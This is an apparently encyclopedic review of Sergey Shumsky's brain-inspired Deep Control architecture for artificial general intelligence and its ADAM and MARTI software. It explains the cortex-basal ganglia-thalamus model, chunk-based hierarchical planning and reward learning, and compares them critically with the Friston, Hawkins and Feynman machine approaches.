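# Sergey Shumsky's brain-inspired architecture for artificial general intelligence

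## Shumsky's programme and the brain circuit it copies

Deep Control is a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could compete with people in every kind of mental work. The Russian physicist Sergey Shumsky has been developing it since at least 2015. He models it on the mammalian brain, particularly the circuit that joins the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the basal ganglia (cell clusters buried beneath it) and the thalamus (a relay near the centre of the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex). Two lines of software implement the design. Shumsky and Oleg Baskov built ADAM (Adaptive Deep Autonomous Machine), and Igor Pivovarov and Shumsky built MARTI (Modular ARTificial Intelligence).

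Shumsky was a senior researcher at the Lebedev Physics Institute in Moscow when he lectured on the programme to a neural-computing school in January 2015. He had led projects on neural associative memory and Russian speech recognition in the 1990s, and since 2009 he had chaired the board of Aikumen, a company that makes expert systems for businesses. In the lecture, *Reverse-Engineering the Brain Architecture* (Shumsky, 2015), he already used the name Deep Control for the autonomous control systems he expected to come after deep learning, which was then used mainly to recognise patterns. These systems would keep learning for as long as they ran.

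Shumsky gave a lecture on "deep structural learning" in 2018 and published a book in Russian, *Machine Intelligence*, in 2019. The ADAM project started in early 2020, and by 2022 Shumsky was publishing from a laboratory for cognitive architectures at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. *Brain-inspired new agi architectures* (Shumsky, 2022), a plenary report, traces the design to the evolution of the brain, and *ADAM: a model of artificial psyche* (Shumsky, 2022) gives a compact technical account of it. Pivovarov and Shumsky (2022) presented the other line of software in *MARTI-4* and say they wrote it in their free time. Shumsky and Baskov (2023) presented ADAM at the main AGI conference in *ADAM: A Prototype of Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic AGI*. The latest paper is *MARTI-5* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025), which lists Shumsky's affiliation as a company, Symbolic Mind Inc.

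### One kind of learning for each part of the brain

Machine learning methods differ in the feedback the learner gets. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, and the learner adjusts itself until its own answers match. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and receives a number, the reward, instead of the right answers. The reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. In unsupervised learning, the learner gets neither answers nor rewards and looks for regularities in the data, such as features that often occur together.

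The 2015 lecture assigns one of these to each large part of the brain, following a scheme that the neuroscientist Kenji Doya published in 2000. The cortex learns without supervision, storing patterns that recur in what the animal senses and does. The basal ganglia learn from reward which of those patterns are worth carrying out. The cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, learns under supervision, using the decisions that the cortex and basal ganglia have already reached as its correct answers. Shumsky worked at this level because, he argued, knowledge of the brain's overall organisation had advanced, while research on cell groups, synapses and genes still raised far more questions than it answered. He said an engineer could lose decades studying those details.

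Most of the human cortex is neocortex, a sheet two to three millimetres thick with six layers of cells. In Shumsky's account, the upper layers, II and III, exchange signals with other areas of the cortex. Layer IV combines signals from those areas with signals from below the cortex. The result then passes down through layer V, which projects to the basal ganglia, and layer VI, which projects to the thalamus. Activity in the upper layers clusters around 40 cycles a second, while layer V passes its signal on only about ten times a second.

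Shumsky explains the delay with a theory that Randall O'Reilly and colleagues published in 2014, only months before he adopted it. It holds that the lower layers keep a compressed summary of the recent past, which the thalamus feeds back into layer IV, where it mixes with the next batch of input. A tenth of a second is long enough to collect signals from distant areas before the next round of compression. The cortex would then register both where an object is and how it has been moving, which helps it predict what comes next. The supporting evidence, as Shumsky reports it, was a computer model of the visual cortex that recognised objects in changing scenes better with this feedback. That result shows the feedback is useful but doesn't establish whether the brain has it.

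The cortical sheet is divided into columns. Shumsky uses the word for groups of some 10,000 neurons, 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres wide, that each respond to a particular combination of inputs. Neighbouring columns inhibit one another, so only one column out of several dozen wins within a radius of about a millimetre. He calls such a neighbourhood a hypercolumn and estimates that a human has about 100,000 of them, each registering one feature, such as the direction of a line or a speech sound. Pivovarov and Shumsky later count about 200 million columns in the human neocortex. That figure fits the "minicolumn" of about 100 neurons, which Shumsky warns in the 2015 lecture not to confuse with the column. The programme's basic unit is therefore about a hundred times smaller in its latest statement than in its first.

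### Round the loop

Competition between neighbouring columns does not select between distant areas of the cortex. Shumsky argues that the cortex alone would produce spreading waves of association and never concentrate on one course of action. The loop through the basal ganglia and the thalamus selects one.

Several areas of the cortex become active at once, each representing a possible action. Every active area excites the thalamus, which excites it in return, and this positive feedback keeps the activity going long enough for distant areas to come into agreement. Meanwhile, layer V of the cortex sends a copy of the activity to the striatum, the input part of the basal ganglia, where two populations of cells together estimate how much reward the action is likely to bring. The subthalamic nucleus carries the average level of activity across all the competing actions. If an action's expected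 reward is below that average, the basal ganglia inhibit the thalamus, the feedback stops and the activity dies away. If it is above, they lift the inhibition and the activity grows. It can take several rounds before only one action is left, and Shumsky identifies the drawn-out cases with the experience of a hard choice.

The estimates themselves come from dopamine, a chemical that changes how strongly neurons connect. Write $Q^+$ for the activity of the striatal cells whose connections dopamine strengthens, $Q^-$ for that of the cells whose connections it weakens, and $r$ for the reward. The amount of dopamine released is then

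$$\delta = r + Q^- - Q^+$$

and after each release $Q^+$ rises by $\alpha\delta$ while $Q^-$ falls by $\beta\delta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. The difference $Q^+ - Q^-$ is the reward that the animal expects, so $\delta$ measures surprise. Suppose that $\alpha + \beta = 0.1$, that the expectation starts at zero and that an action always brings a reward of 1. The first reward releases one unit of dopamine, the second 0.9, and the twentieth only about 0.14. Once the animal fully expects the reward, learning stops.

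Shumsky says this mechanism produces far-sighted behaviour, but his equations don't account for it. They compare each reward with a running average of past rewards and have no term for the value of the situation that an action leads to. Standard reinforcement learning uses that term to assign credit for a late reward to an early action. Shumsky notes that his account differs from the standard one and gives a biological reason, that animals pursue the feeling of pleasant surprise whether or not it is useful to them. The 2022 ADAM paper nevertheless adopts SARSA, a textbook rule that includes the missing term.

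The basal ganglia are far smaller than the cortex, and Shumsky estimates how finely they can control it. He starts from some 300,000 output neurons in a human and assumes that they work in groups of at least 100, which gives about 3,000 separate gates. Dividing 100,000 hypercolumns among them gives roughly 30 per gate. In this account, the basal ganglia select which patch of cortex can act, and the columns inside the patch determine the details. The estimate is rough, because the 100,000 hypercolumns span the whole neocortex, while he describes each gate as covering a share of the frontal lobe alone. Counting only the frontal lobe's hypercolumns would make the patches smaller. He also estimates from the energy use of neurons that no more than a fifth of the cortex can work at full intensity at any moment, and concludes that the basal ganglia keep over 90% of the area they control shut off.

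*Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop* (2024) builds on a similar loop, which it presents as a hypothesis. In this loop, the cortex predicts an action, and the basal ganglia, learning from reward, decide whether and when to release it through the thalamus. The cortex has already selected the action when the basal ganglia give or withhold a "Go" signal, whereas in Shumsky's scheme rival actions reach the basal ganglia together and are compared there. Deep Control borrows the features common to both versions, in which the thalamus acts as a gate and the basal ganglia learn from reward how to control it.

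### The cerebellum

A circuit with a lot of feedback takes time to settle, and an animal in danger may not have that time. In Shumsky's account, the cerebellum acts faster. It stores solutions that the slower circuit has found and reproduces them in a single pass, without feedback. He treats it as a perceptron, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of neural network.

About 200 million fibres bring the cerebellum detailed information about the current situation, most of it from the cortex. A huge number of tiny granule cells each respond to a random combination of a few of these inputs. About 15 million large Purkinje cells then add up the granule cells' signals, each through around 100,000 adjustable connections. About once a second, a Purkinje cell also receives a powerful signal along a single "climbing" fibre, which duplicates the decision that the cortex and basal ganglia have just made.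 If $x$ is the activity of a granule cell, $y$ the Purkinje cell's output and $y_0$ the decision to be copied, the strength of the connection between the two cells changes in proportion to $x(y_0 - y)$. The change shrinks to zero as the copy becomes exact, and by then the cortex is free for other tasks. Shumsky extends this from movements to thoughts because part of the cerebellum's output returns to the frontal cortex.

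The software does not implement the cerebellar part of the 2015 scheme. ADAM's modules include no counterpart of the cerebellum, and Pivovarov and Shumsky describe MARTI as a model of the neocortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. Their 2025 paper therefore bases its claim that the architecture is brain-like on the combination of predictive learning in the cortex and reward learning in the basal ganglia. They connect this combination with the "super-learning" hypothesis, which Daniele Caligiore and colleagues proposed in 2019.

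### From tenths of a second to years

A loop that picks one action at a time does not by itself explain how a person plans a journey. Shumsky's 2022 ADAM paper describes this problem using the "standard model of the mind". John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published that model in 2017 to summarise what the leading computer models of human thought have in common. In this model, a central working memory holds whatever the mind is currently dealing with. It is surrounded by a long-term memory for facts, another for rules of behaviour, and modules for perception and movement. The mind works through cognitive acts, each of which takes some tenths of a second to select one rule and carry it out. All complex behaviour consists of chains of these acts.

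Shumsky accepts most of this, including the cognitive act as the unit of behaviour, and maps it onto his circuit, where working memory is the current activity of the cortex and the basal ganglia control what enters it. But he finds no account of how the chains form when they run for minutes, days or years. Rules in the standard model can contain other rules, so a plan can have stages and sub-stages, but a programmer has to write that hierarchy by hand. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2019 that all existing methods of hierarchical planning depended on hierarchies made by people, and that nobody yet understood how a machine could learn them from experience.

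Trying every chain is hopeless, because $c$ choices at each of $L$ steps give $c^L$ chains. With three choices per step, 20 steps give $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion chains. If each act takes a quarter of a second, those 20 steps cover five seconds, and the number of chains for an hour of behaviour has almost 6,900 digits.

Shumsky's example of a machine facing this explosion is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network rates a position and suggests good moves, but only for the next step. To choose well, the program must also explore a large tree of continuations, tens of moves deep, at every move. Shumsky calls this brute force, which is unfair because AlphaZero samples the tree rather than enumerating the billions of chains. As Shumsky and Baskov acknowledge a year later, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the branches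 that the network rates as promising. A narrower criticism still holds, which is that AlphaZero builds its plans out of single moves and so must search a deeper tree whenever it looks further ahead.

Shumsky argues that people plan from the general to the particular. They settle on a broad intention, divide it into stages, and work out the details of each stage only when they reach it. This can greatly reduce the number of comparisons. The 20 steps in the earlier example can be split into five stages of four steps. Each stage then has $3^4 = 81$ possible sequences, which can be sorted into three families of 27. Choosing a family for every stage means comparing $3^5 = 243$ outlines, and filling in the stages one at a time adds $5 \times 27 = 135$ comparisons, for a total of 378 instead of 3.5 billion. However, the planner must be able to tell how good a family is before examining the sequences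 in it, and this depends entirely on how well the sequences were sorted. Learning to sort them well is the hard part, which Deep Control is meant to automate.

In the 2015 lecture, Shumsky explained human thought somewhat differently. He distinguished a quick mode, in which the circuit responds to the situation from habit, from a slow one, in which part of the brain disconnects from the world, imagines several courses of action and compares their outcomes. The slow mode is itself a search through alternatives, though a very small one, since working memory can handle only about seven items. He also described the brain as a hierarchy in which the limbic system registers the body's needs and sets a goal, the prefrontal cortex draws up a plan, and areas closer to the muscles break the plan down into movements. The later papers rely almost entirely on that hierarchy.

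Shumsky's papers also overstate how unusual Deep Control is in having a planning hierarchy. Shumsky wrote in 2022 that deep learning still lacked hierarchical planning, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, a 2020 review, had already described several deep-learning systems that choose among multi-step actions, some with higher levels that update more slowly than lower ones. In 2023, Shumsky and Baskov concede that many such attempts exist, but object that nearly all stop at two levels because levels that train at the same time tend to destabilise one another.

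They also argue that learning takes much longer when the planning horizon is long. By their estimate, Q-learning, a standard way of estimating long-run reward, needs a number of iterations that is roughly the cube of the horizon, so a horizon of 100 steps takes millions of iterations, while one of about ten steps takes only a few hundred. Deep Control therefore keeps the horizon short at every level and makes the steps longer from one level to the next. If each level reached ten times as far as the one below, five levels of quarter-second acts would cover an hour and nine would cover a year.

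## The cortex as a memory that compresses and predicts

Every layer of Deep Control has the same parts. A layer receives a stream of vectors (lists of numbers), turns each vector into a symbol, joins frequent runs of symbols into chunks and counts which chunk follows which. These steps make up Shumsky's model of the cortex, and none of them needs a reward. The value function, his counterpart of the basal ganglia, then ranks the possibilities that the cortex predicts.

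The bottom layer receives a vector containing the agent's sensor readings, its motor commands and the latest reward, and forecasts the next vector. The agent can check the sensor part of the forecast a moment later, and it sends the motor part as its command. Shumsky considers this an advantage over ordinary deep reinforcement learning because the agent can learn at every step, even when no reward arrives.

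### From vectors to symbols

The encoder groups similar vectors into clusters and replaces each vector with the label of its cluster. A single clustering with $K$ clusters can distinguish only $K$ situations. Shumsky therefore runs $H$ clusterings side by side, each dividing the same inputs differently, and the symbol becomes a list of $H$ labels, with $K^H$ possible lists. Seven clusterings of 30 clusters give $30^7$, or about $2 \times 10^{10}$ codes, but the encoder stores only 210 clusters. Shumsky picked these numbers to exceed $10^{10}$, his upper estimate of the number of cognitive acts in a human life. Four acts a second for 80 years gives about that many.

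This figure is a maximum, because a clustering that divides the inputs in the same way as another adds no new codes. Seven identical clusterings would give only 30 codes. Shumsky and Baskov (2023) call the clusterings "heads", after the parts of a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that each attend to a different aspect of the data, but they give no rule for making the clusterings differ. In MARTI, Pivovarov and Shumsky address this by giving different columns random parts of the input.

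A code made of several labels also preserves similarity. Two vectors that lie close together usually share most of their labels, so the agent can recognise that a new situation resembles a familiar one. If it used 20 billion unrelated labels instead, it would have to learn about each situation from scratch.

### From symbols to chunks

The parser looks for symbols that tend to follow one another. It uses byte pair encoding, a file-compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994. Once a pair of neighbouring symbols has occurred more often than some threshold, the parser adds the pair to its dictionary as a chunk and treats it as one unit. That chunk can join with its neighbours in the same way, so chunks get longer with experience.

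The counts sit in the semantic memory. Write $C_{mm'}$ for the number of times that chunk $m'$ has followed chunk $m$. Dividing by the row total gives the probability that $m'$ comes next:

$$p(m' \mid m) = \frac{C_{mm'}}{\sum_{k} C_{mk}}$$

Take the stream ABABCABABC, with a threshold of 3. Counting every neighbouring pair gives this table:

| | followed by A | followed by B | followed by C |
|---|---|---|---|
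| A | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only AB, which occurs four times, is above the threshold. Replacing it with X shortens the stream from ten symbols to six, XXCXXC. In the new stream, X is followed by X twice and by C twice, so the table gives each a probability of one half. After C, it gives X a probability of one.

So far the compression hasn't improved the predictions. The uncertainty that used to come after B now comes after X, because the table uses only the previous chunk and therefore gives the same prediction after the first X of a pair as after the second. If the same five letters keep repeating, the pair XX soon passes the threshold too and becomes a chunk Y. The stream then reads YCYC, and C follows Y every time. Because longer chunks include more of the preceding letters, Deep Control can use a very simple table, which on its own could represent only dependencies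 between neighbours.

The example simplifies what ADAM does. ADAM works on a live stream and can't go back to rewrite it, so X would come into use only after the fourth AB. The parser holds the latest chunks in a short stack, and at each step it adds to the count of only the pair with the strongest connection so far, not every neighbouring pair. It measures connection strength as $\sum_h \ln(1 + C^h_{mm'})$, summed over the $H$ clusterings. This tends to widen the gap between common pairs and rare ones. The parser merges a pair only if every clustering has the combined chunk in its dictionary. If one of them lacks it, the parser moves the oldest chunk out of the stack and up to the next layer.

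Each clustering has its own dictionary and its own table, which saves a great deal of memory. Initially, the seven 30-by-30 tables contain 6,300 entries in total, while a single table for all the combined codes would need about $5 \times 10^{20}$. However, separate tables can't record how the next label in one clustering depends on the present label in another.

Shumsky and Baskov describe the chunks as the most valuable chains of symbols, but their merging rule uses only frequency. A rare sequence that always brings a large reward isn't merged into a chunk until it has occurred often enough. Reward still influences merging indirectly, because an agent that repeats what has worked before makes rewarded sequences frequent.

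### How one layer gives rise to the next

Deep Control sorts sequences into families for planning by comparing the contexts in which they occur. For each chunk, the layer computes a semantic vector, which lists the probabilities of everything that follows the chunk, then of everything that precedes it. In XXCXXC, X is followed by X and C equally often, and preceded by X twice and by C once. With X listed before C, its semantic vector is therefore $(1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 1/3)$.

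The encoder of the layer above then clusters these vectors, just as the bottom encoder clusters sensor readings. For example, a robot might learn two chunks, pushing a door and pulling a door. Both tend to come after walking up to a door and before walking through it, so their semantic vectors are nearly the same and the encoder puts them in one cluster. The upper layer now has a single symbol for "open the door", which nobody had to define. When a plan includes that symbol, the layer below chooses between pushing and pulling according to the situation. Shumsky and Baskov take the idea from linguistics, where programs have long represented a word's meaning by the words around it, and they cite Wittgenstein's remark that meaning is use.

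Context is a sensible criterion, but it covers only a chunk's immediate neighbours. Two corridors might start at the same junction and open onto similar rooms, but one room might lead to a dead end several chunks later. The upper layer would give both corridors the same symbol and plan as if they were interchangeable. The lower layer's value function could correct this only if the difference appeared within its short horizon.

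ADAM begins with one layer and adds another when the top layer has stored enough semantic vectors to cluster. This should reduce the instability that arises when layers train together, but not remove it, because the lower layer keeps learning after the upper one has formed its clusters. Each new chunk adds a row and a column to the lower layer's table, which lengthens every semantic vector. Shumsky and Baskov don't explain how the existing clusters adapt.

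### How far ahead a stack of layers could look

Shumsky and Baskov limit a chunk to about ten symbols. On the bottom layer, where a symbol lasts one time step, a chunk covers at most 10 steps. A symbol on the second layer stands for a whole chunk from the first, so a chunk there covers at most $10 \times 10 = 100$ steps, and one on the third layer at most 1,000. Every layer predicts only one chunk ahead, so the work of planning grows with the number of layers, while the horizon grows exponentially.

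These figures are calculated from the design, not measured, and they assume that every chunk reaches its full length. If chunks averaged three symbols, three layers would cover 27 steps, and passing 1,000 would take seven. In MARTI-4, Pivovarov and Shumsky limited chunks to one symbol on the first layer and four on the second, and they report that it usually predicted two or three steps ahead.

The upper layers also have less data to learn from. With full-length chunks, a million time steps yield 100,000 chunks on the first layer, 10,000 on the second and 1,000 on the third. Shumsky and Baskov present this as an advantage, since each layer trains faster than the one before it. But a table of transition counts needs many observations to be reliable, and an agent meant to plan over months would encounter very few examples of what it is trying to predict.

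### How well the parts match the cortex

The encoder has the best support from neuroscience. Shumsky identifies each clustering with a hypercolumn and each cluster with one of the columns that compete inside it, so the winning column in effect labels the input. He cites the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who reviewed the experimental evidence for columns in 1997, and Teuvo Kohonen, who showed in 1982 how competition can produce such a code. In Kohonen's model, the unit that responds most strongly to an input adjusts itself and its neighbours towards that input, and similar inputs come to activate units that lie close together. This makes it plausible that a patch of cortex can cluster its inputs, but it doesn't establish that the brain combines the labels of separate patches into a code like ADAM's.

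The parser and the semantic memory have no such precedent. Shumsky assigns them to "recursive modules", which would store sequences because they receive their own output as input. In his sketch, a central hypercolumn with long-range connections encodes input from elsewhere, and a ring of hypercolumns with only local connections encodes the order of the central one's symbols. Shumsky calls these modules hypothetical. Pivovarov and Shumsky likewise call their sequence-memorising hypercolumn "our conjecture".

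The two papers also assign different roles to columns and hypercolumns. In Shumsky's account, a column stands for one symbol and the hypercolumn for the whole alphabet. In Pivovarov and Shumsky's, a single column has 20 to 30 symbols, and the hypercolumn is a group of columns that stores sequences. The programme proposed both versions in the same year, which suggests that the evidence about columns does not establish what they compute.

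*Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) proposes a rival theory of sequence memory that needs no special modules. In this theory, a single neuron can recognise hundreds of contexts in which it is likely to fire. When one of these contexts occurs, the neuron moves slightly closer to firing. If the expected input then arrives, the neuron responds first, and fast local inhibition silences its neighbours. The same input can therefore activate different cells depending on what came before. In the example above, the second X would activate different cells from the first, so the network would not need to store XX as a chunk. Hawkins and Ahmad simulated a network of such neurons and found that it learned sequences robustly over a wide range of settings. It is still uncertain whether the cortex works this way, but they specify their mechanism down to individual cells, and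 Shumsky does not specify his in that detail.

### What sets Deep Control apart from other models of the cortex

Deep Control shares with its competitors the general idea that the cortex predicts its input. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has spent decades developing a theory in which the brain constantly generates explanations of its sensations and corrects them. In *The phantastic organ*, a review of this tradition, Friston and Parr (2026) even say that the view of perception as inference now dominates neuroscience. Shumsky and his co-authors therefore base their claim to novelty on more specific points.

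One difference is in what the model learns to predict. As Shumsky and Baskov describe Friston's hierarchical models, each higher-level state starts a trajectory of states on the level below, and a table gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Deep Control, they say, learns transitions between whole trajectories instead. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because if a higher state stands for a lower trajectory, a transition between two higher states is already a transition between trajectories.

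*From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit with "renormalising generative models", in which each level represents both a state and a path. The state describes where the system is, and the path is the rule by which it is currently changing. Paths can have their own transition probabilities. A state on one level fixes the starting state and the path on the level below, so the higher levels represent sequences of sequences. The program also builds the hierarchy from data, as Deep Control is meant to do. In one demonstration, it compressed a video of a dove flapping its wings by pairing frames and then pairing the pairs, which reduced each 32-frame cycle to eight events.

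The two programs still differ in how they divide time and form higher-level states. Friston's cuts time into blocks of equal length, usually pairs, so it would need ten levels to cover 1,024 steps. Shumsky's chunks vary in length and follow the regularities in the data, which suits behaviour whose stages last different amounts of time. In Friston's construction step, recurring patterns become states because they look alike. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this step. In Deep Control, two chunks that look entirely different can share a symbol if they occur in similar contexts, so it is better suited to recognising that two actions are different ways of doing the same thing.

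Shumsky and Baskov also said that they were more concerned than Friston with practical learning algorithms. That was fair in 2023 but is harder to maintain now that Friston and colleagues have applied their method to images, video, music and simple Atari-like games. A model trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits correctly classified 95.1% of 1,000 new ones. That result is modest, since ordinary neural networks exceed 99% on the same task. Friston and colleagues declined to benchmark their examples. Zaghw and colleagues, who translated the program into Python and reproduced its results, still list comparison with other methods as future work.

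Pivovarov and Shumsky's other main claim is that Deep Control differs from other models of the neocortex by combining Hebbian learning in the cortex with reinforcement learning in the basal ganglia. They name two of these other models, Jeff Hawkins's theory and the Feynman machine. Hebbian learning strengthens the connections between cells that are active together, and the Deep Control software implements it by counting which symbols follow one another.

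The claim holds against Hawkins. His Thousand Brains Theory gives the column a much more demanding job than Shumsky does. A column that receives touch from one fingertip can learn the shape of an entire mug, because it also receives information about the finger's movement and can work out where on the mug each sensation came from. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, extend the theory to the connections between columns and through the thalamus, but even their August 2026 revision leaves out the cortex's projections to the striatum. Software called Monty is based on the theory. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), a white paper on Monty's design, calls it a simple, first-generation implementation. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, published the first quantitative tests of Monty, in which it learned to recognise household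 objects and their orientation. They regard reinforcement learning as compatible with Monty but leave it to future research.

Hawkins's theory also conflicts with the basic structure of Deep Control, in which only the bottom layer exchanges signals with the outside world and the layers above it work on summaries. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the cortex is organised differently. The first two visual areas, for example, both receive input that originates in the retina, and as far as anyone knows every column has an output to motor centres. They conclude that the areas work in parallel as well as in sequence, an arrangement they call a "heterarchy". If they are right, a strict stack of layers is a poor copy of the cortex, though it may still be good engineering.

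Shumsky and Baskov acknowledge that the Feynman machine is the closest relative of Deep Control. *Feynman Machine* (Laukien, Crowder and Byrne, 2016) describes a stack of encoders and decoders in which each pair predicts the state of the layer below one step ahead, using feedback from the layer above. In every layer, only the most active units stay on, and the learning rules are local. The claim about reward does not hold as stated here, because Laukien and colleagues had already built reinforcement-learning agents around the stack. They reported results comparable with leading methods on several standard tasks, though they gave no scores. They didn't model the basal ganglia, so the remaining novelty of Deep Control is that it assigns reward learning to that brain structure.

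Shumsky and Baskov distinguish the two systems differently, calling the Feynman machine purely analog and their own system neuro-symbolic. Their description of the Feynman machine was out of date when they published it. Ogma (2017), the company behind the machine, had already released EOgmaNeo, a version of the software that accepts only discrete input. This input consists of columns with exactly one active unit in each, the same kind of code as ADAM's list of cluster labels. One of the tools supplied for producing it is a clustering program. A sample layer in the documentation has 16 columns of 32 units and can represent $32^{16}$, or about $10^{24}$, states.

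Later versions also share Deep Control's growing time horizon. According to *Ogma's Sparse Predictive Hierarchies*, a 2022 forum discussion of the software, each layer usually runs at half the rate of the one below, so every added layer doubles the time span the system covers. The remaining difference is Deep Control's dictionary, which stores sequences of varying length as explicit units. A person can read these units to see how the agent interprets its situation and what it plans to do next.

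## Choosing actions by reward: the basal ganglia and the thalamus

The semantic memory lists the chunks that could come next, and the value function ranks them. In ADAM, Shumsky trains the value function with the SARSA rule:

$$V(w) \leftarrow V(w) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma V(w') - V(w)\bigr)$$

Here $w$ is a chunk the agent has completed, $w'$ is the chunk that followed it, and $r$ is the reward collected during $w$. $V(w)$ is the agent's estimate of that reward plus later rewards. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Shumsky and Baskov set $\gamma = (T-1)/T$, where $T$ is the planning horizon, so a horizon of ten gives a discount of 0.9.

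Suppose a robot values the chunk "walk to the charger" at 2. It collects a reward of 1 on the way and then starts "plug in", which it values at 5. This experience suggests a value of $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$ for walking to the charger, which is 3.5 more than the old estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value rises by 0.35, to 2.35. It would have risen even without the reward on the way, because plugging in is valuable. Credit therefore moves backwards one chunk at a time, and since a chunk can hold about ten symbols, a single update can move credit back about ten time steps.

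The rule discounts every chunk equally, however long it lasts. If one chunk reaches a goal in two steps and another takes ten, both get the same value. The standard method for multi-step actions multiplies by $\gamma$ once per step, which would give factors of 0.81 and 0.35 for $\gamma = 0.9$. ADAM's rule doesn't favor the quicker route unless each step has its own penalty.

### A plan on its way down

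In their theory of the agent, Shumsky and Baskov multiply each candidate chunk's value by its probability in the semantic memory, because the most valuable chunk may rarely follow the present one. For example, a chunk worth 3 that follows half the time scores 1.5, so the agent chooses it over a chunk worth 10 that follows one time in ten and scores 1.

This goes wrong when values are negative, as they are in any task where each step loses a point. A chunk worth −10 with a probability of 0.1 scores −1, while one worth −3 with a probability of 0.5 scores −1.5, so the agent would pick the worse and less likely chunk. Adding a large enough constant to every value would fix this. Their description of the software mentions only picking the plan with the highest "expected value", so ADAM may avoid the problem.

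The top layer's planner makes this choice whenever its parser finds a new chunk. In the earlier example, a robot has one upper-layer symbol for "open the door", which covers both pushing and pulling. Once the upper planner has picked a plan that includes this symbol, the decoder looks up all the lower-level chunks that have carried it out before and sends them down as a ranked list of candidates.

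Each time a new symbol arrives, the lower planner deletes the candidates on its list that no longer fit and picks the most valuable of the rest. If the robot leans on the door and the door doesn't move, the incoming symbol rules out "push" and leaves "pull". On the bottom layer, the decoder converts the next symbol of the chosen chunk into a vector of sensor forecasts and motor commands, and the arm moves. If the decoder can't look up a plan, it chooses a candidate by majority vote among the clusterings.

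The robot can thus change its method without giving up its aim. But information about a problem reaches the upper layer late, because the parser passes it up only after finishing a chunk. Shumsky and Baskov also don't explain what the lower planner does if every candidate fails.

They also do not explain how ADAM explores. Shumsky's outline of the program begins with a phase that gathers data for the first layer, and after that the planner always takes the best option it has learned. The probabilities it uses come partly from its own past choices, which further favours habits. Such a learner can settle on a mediocre routine and never try a better one.

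### MARTI-4: many narrow columns and one vote

Pivovarov and Shumsky divide the work differently in MARTI-4, which they tested on the Atari game Pong. Its thalamus distributes the sensor data, which in this test is the contents of the game console's memory. It draws random samples from the data and assigns each sample to its own columns. At every step it delivers the new data, leaves idle any column whose input hasn't changed, and sends the chosen action back to the game.

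Each column on the first layer predicts the symbol that most often comes next. A column on the second layer combines the symbols of three first-layer columns with a letter for the current action. In the symbol "nABC", for instance, "n" is the action and the other letters describe the situation. The column can therefore look up which actions have led to reward.

The column keeps a reward table with entries for transitions between symbols. When a reward arrives, the column adds all of it to the entry for the latest transition, a fraction $k$ of it to the one before, $k^2$ to the one before that, and so on. If $k$ is 0.5, a reward of 1 adds 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to the entries for the last three transitions, starting with the latest.

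Pivovarov and Shumsky next tried following the column that forecast the highest reward. This failed because at any moment some column was forecasting a very high reward for a wrong action. They attribute the failure to the limited information each column receives. One column may in effect receive only the ball's horizontal position and another only its vertical position, and neither is enough to determine where the paddle should go. Choosing the highest of many such forecasts tends to select the most exaggerated one.

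The table probably adds to the problem because it stores total rewards rather than averages. A transition that brought a reward of 1 in ten out of 1,000 tries has a total of 10, while a far more reliable one that brought it in five out of five has a total of only 5.

The rule that replaced the maximum counts columns and ignores the size of their forecasts. For each action, the striatum counts the columns with at least one positive entry for it, and the action with the highest count wins. Here is a case with three columns:

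| | Forecast for "up" | Forecast for "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Column 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Column 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Highest forecast | 9 | 2 |
| Sum of forecasts | 8 | 3 |
| Columns in favour | 1 | 2 |

Because of a single column, "up" has both the highest forecast and the largest sum, but the vote selects "down". The striatum then selects the column with the highest forecast for "down" as the winner, but the vote has already determined the move.

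The vote counts only how many columns forecast a gain, so exaggerated gains don't distort it, but forecast losses are ignored, however large. Suppose that three columns forecast a gain of 1 from "down" and two forecast a loss of 50, while two forecast a gain of 1 from "up" and none forecasts a loss. "Down" still wins by three to two. This matters little in Pong, where a player never loses more than one point at a time, but it would matter much more for a robot that could fall down a staircase.

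### A reward for pleasant surprises

In many games the reward comes hundreds of steps after the action that led to it. Pivovarov and Shumsky therefore give MARTI-4 an internal reward, which they call the "surprise feeling". Each column compares the symbol it predicted with the one that arrived and looks up the reward forecast for both. If the forecast for the actual symbol is much higher, this counts as a surprise. Once the number of surprises passes a threshold, either across many columns at once or in one column several times in a row, every column receives an extra reward of 1.

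For example, most columns might predict that the ball will get past the paddle. If the paddle then hits it, a dozen columns receive symbols that have often preceded a point, and the agent gets its bonus at once. Pivovarov and Shumsky write that the bonus makes learning much faster, but they don't report a run without it, so its contribution is unknown.

ADAM's update already achieves something similar without a bonus. When a low-valued chunk leads to a high-valued one, its value rises, and when it leads to a worse one, its value falls. MARTI-4's bonus has no matching penalty for disappointments. A first-layer column always predicts the more frequent outcome, so if a situation turns out badly seven times in ten and well the other three, the good outcome is a surprise every time. If enough columns react this way, the agent earns a bonus on three visits out of ten and gets no penalty on the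 other seven. It could then learn to seek out this situation, unless the bad outcomes also lose it points in the game.

### Where the software departs from the brain

In Shumsky's 2015 lecture, feedback between the thalamus and cortex keeps rival actions active. MARTI-4 has no such feedback, so its vote ends after one pass, even when the result is close. ADAM has no thalamus or cerebellum module, but its decoder's look-up memory does part of the cerebellum's job by retrieving solutions that worked before.

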